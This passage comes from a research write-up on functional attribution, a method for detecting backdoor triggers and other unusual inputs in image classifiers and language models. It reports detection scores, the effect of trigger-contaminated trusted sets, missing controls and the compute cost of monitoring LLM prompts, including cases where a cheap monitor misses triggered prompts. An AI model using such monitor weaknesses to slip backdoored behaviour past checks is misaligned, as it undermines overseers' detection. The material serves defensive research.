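A lower AUROC on near classes is not necessarily a fault, because a detector of new mechanisms should not flag a new animal that activates only familiar features. But an AUROC of 0.865 means that the method still ranks a random near-class image as more unusual than a random familiar one about 86.5% of the time. The network may process near-class images differently, or the method may be responding to the network's lower confidence on them. The benchmark can't show which explanation is right, because nobody has established which mechanism the network uses on each image.

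The researchers also ran normal photographs, triggered photographs, house numbers and adversarial examples (images with tiny changes calculated to force a wrong answer) through one backdoored CIFAR-10 network. In a two-dimensional plot of the correlations, images clustered mainly by class. Within the classes, adversarial images grouped separately from normal ones, and so did triggered images in the class the backdoor attack targeted. House numbers formed their own distant groups. On a separate network without a backdoor, the offline version detected four types of adversarial attack with AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.98.

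These clusters show that the method can distinguish several kinds of unusual input that a single measure of strangeness might mix together. However, the clusters may not correspond to different mechanisms, and the plot includes no photographs of familiar classes with a harmless change, such as lower brightness.

The closest experiment to a harmless shift changes the trusted set instead of the test images. Keenan and colleagues added random noise to all the trusted images and measured how well the method still separated normal test images from triggered ones:

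| Standard deviation of noise | Average correlation | Class-based | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 0.025 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 0.966 |
| 0.05 | 0.985 | 0.717 | 0.933 |

The class-based version is the best of the three when the trusted set has no noise and by far the worst when it has the most. The simple average's performance hardly changes, so detection can still work when the trusted set and normal test images differ in quality. But the normal and triggered test images were both free of noise. Testing for false alarms would require keeping the trusted set clean and adding the noise to normal test images.

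Contamination in the trusted set hurt the simple average more than noise did. When 5 per cent of the trusted images contained the trigger, the average's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

### The missing control

Keenan and colleagues do not test a harmless covariate shift in which they know that the mechanism stays the same. The irrelevant-feature experiment by Mougan and colleagues comes closer, but it uses synthetic data with three independent features, and a feature that the model does not use should have a Shapley value of zero by definition.

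One useful control would run the triggered images through a network that never learned the backdoor. The pattern would be just as unfamiliar, but there would be no planted mechanism for it to activate. If the scores stayed low, the detector would be responding at least partly to the pattern itself. Another control could use the two-layer network from the experiments on repairs, where halving an image's brightness is known to halve every hidden value but leave the same units active. An experimenter could set the threshold to flag 5 per cent of ordinary images, as Keenan and colleagues suggest for deployment, and count how many of the darkened images the detector flags.

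### The cost of many copies

Functional attribution has to run every trusted and test input through each disturbed copy of the network. On one H100 GPU, this takes about 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 copies of a small image classifier. Using around 250 copies is nearly as accurate and takes about 0.015 seconds. With 1,000 copies, each prompt takes 12 seconds on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 26 seconds on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Activation-based detectors take about 0.1 seconds per prompt on Gemma. Checking a million prompts a day with functional attribution on Llama would occupy about 300 H100s.

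Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest selecting suspicious inputs with an activation-based monitor, which takes little compute, and checking them with functional attribution. If the monitor selected 1 per cent of a million daily prompts, about three processors would be enough. But functional attribution can only catch what the monitor selects. On the biography trigger, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554, so a monitor based on it would discard triggered prompts almost as often as normal ones.
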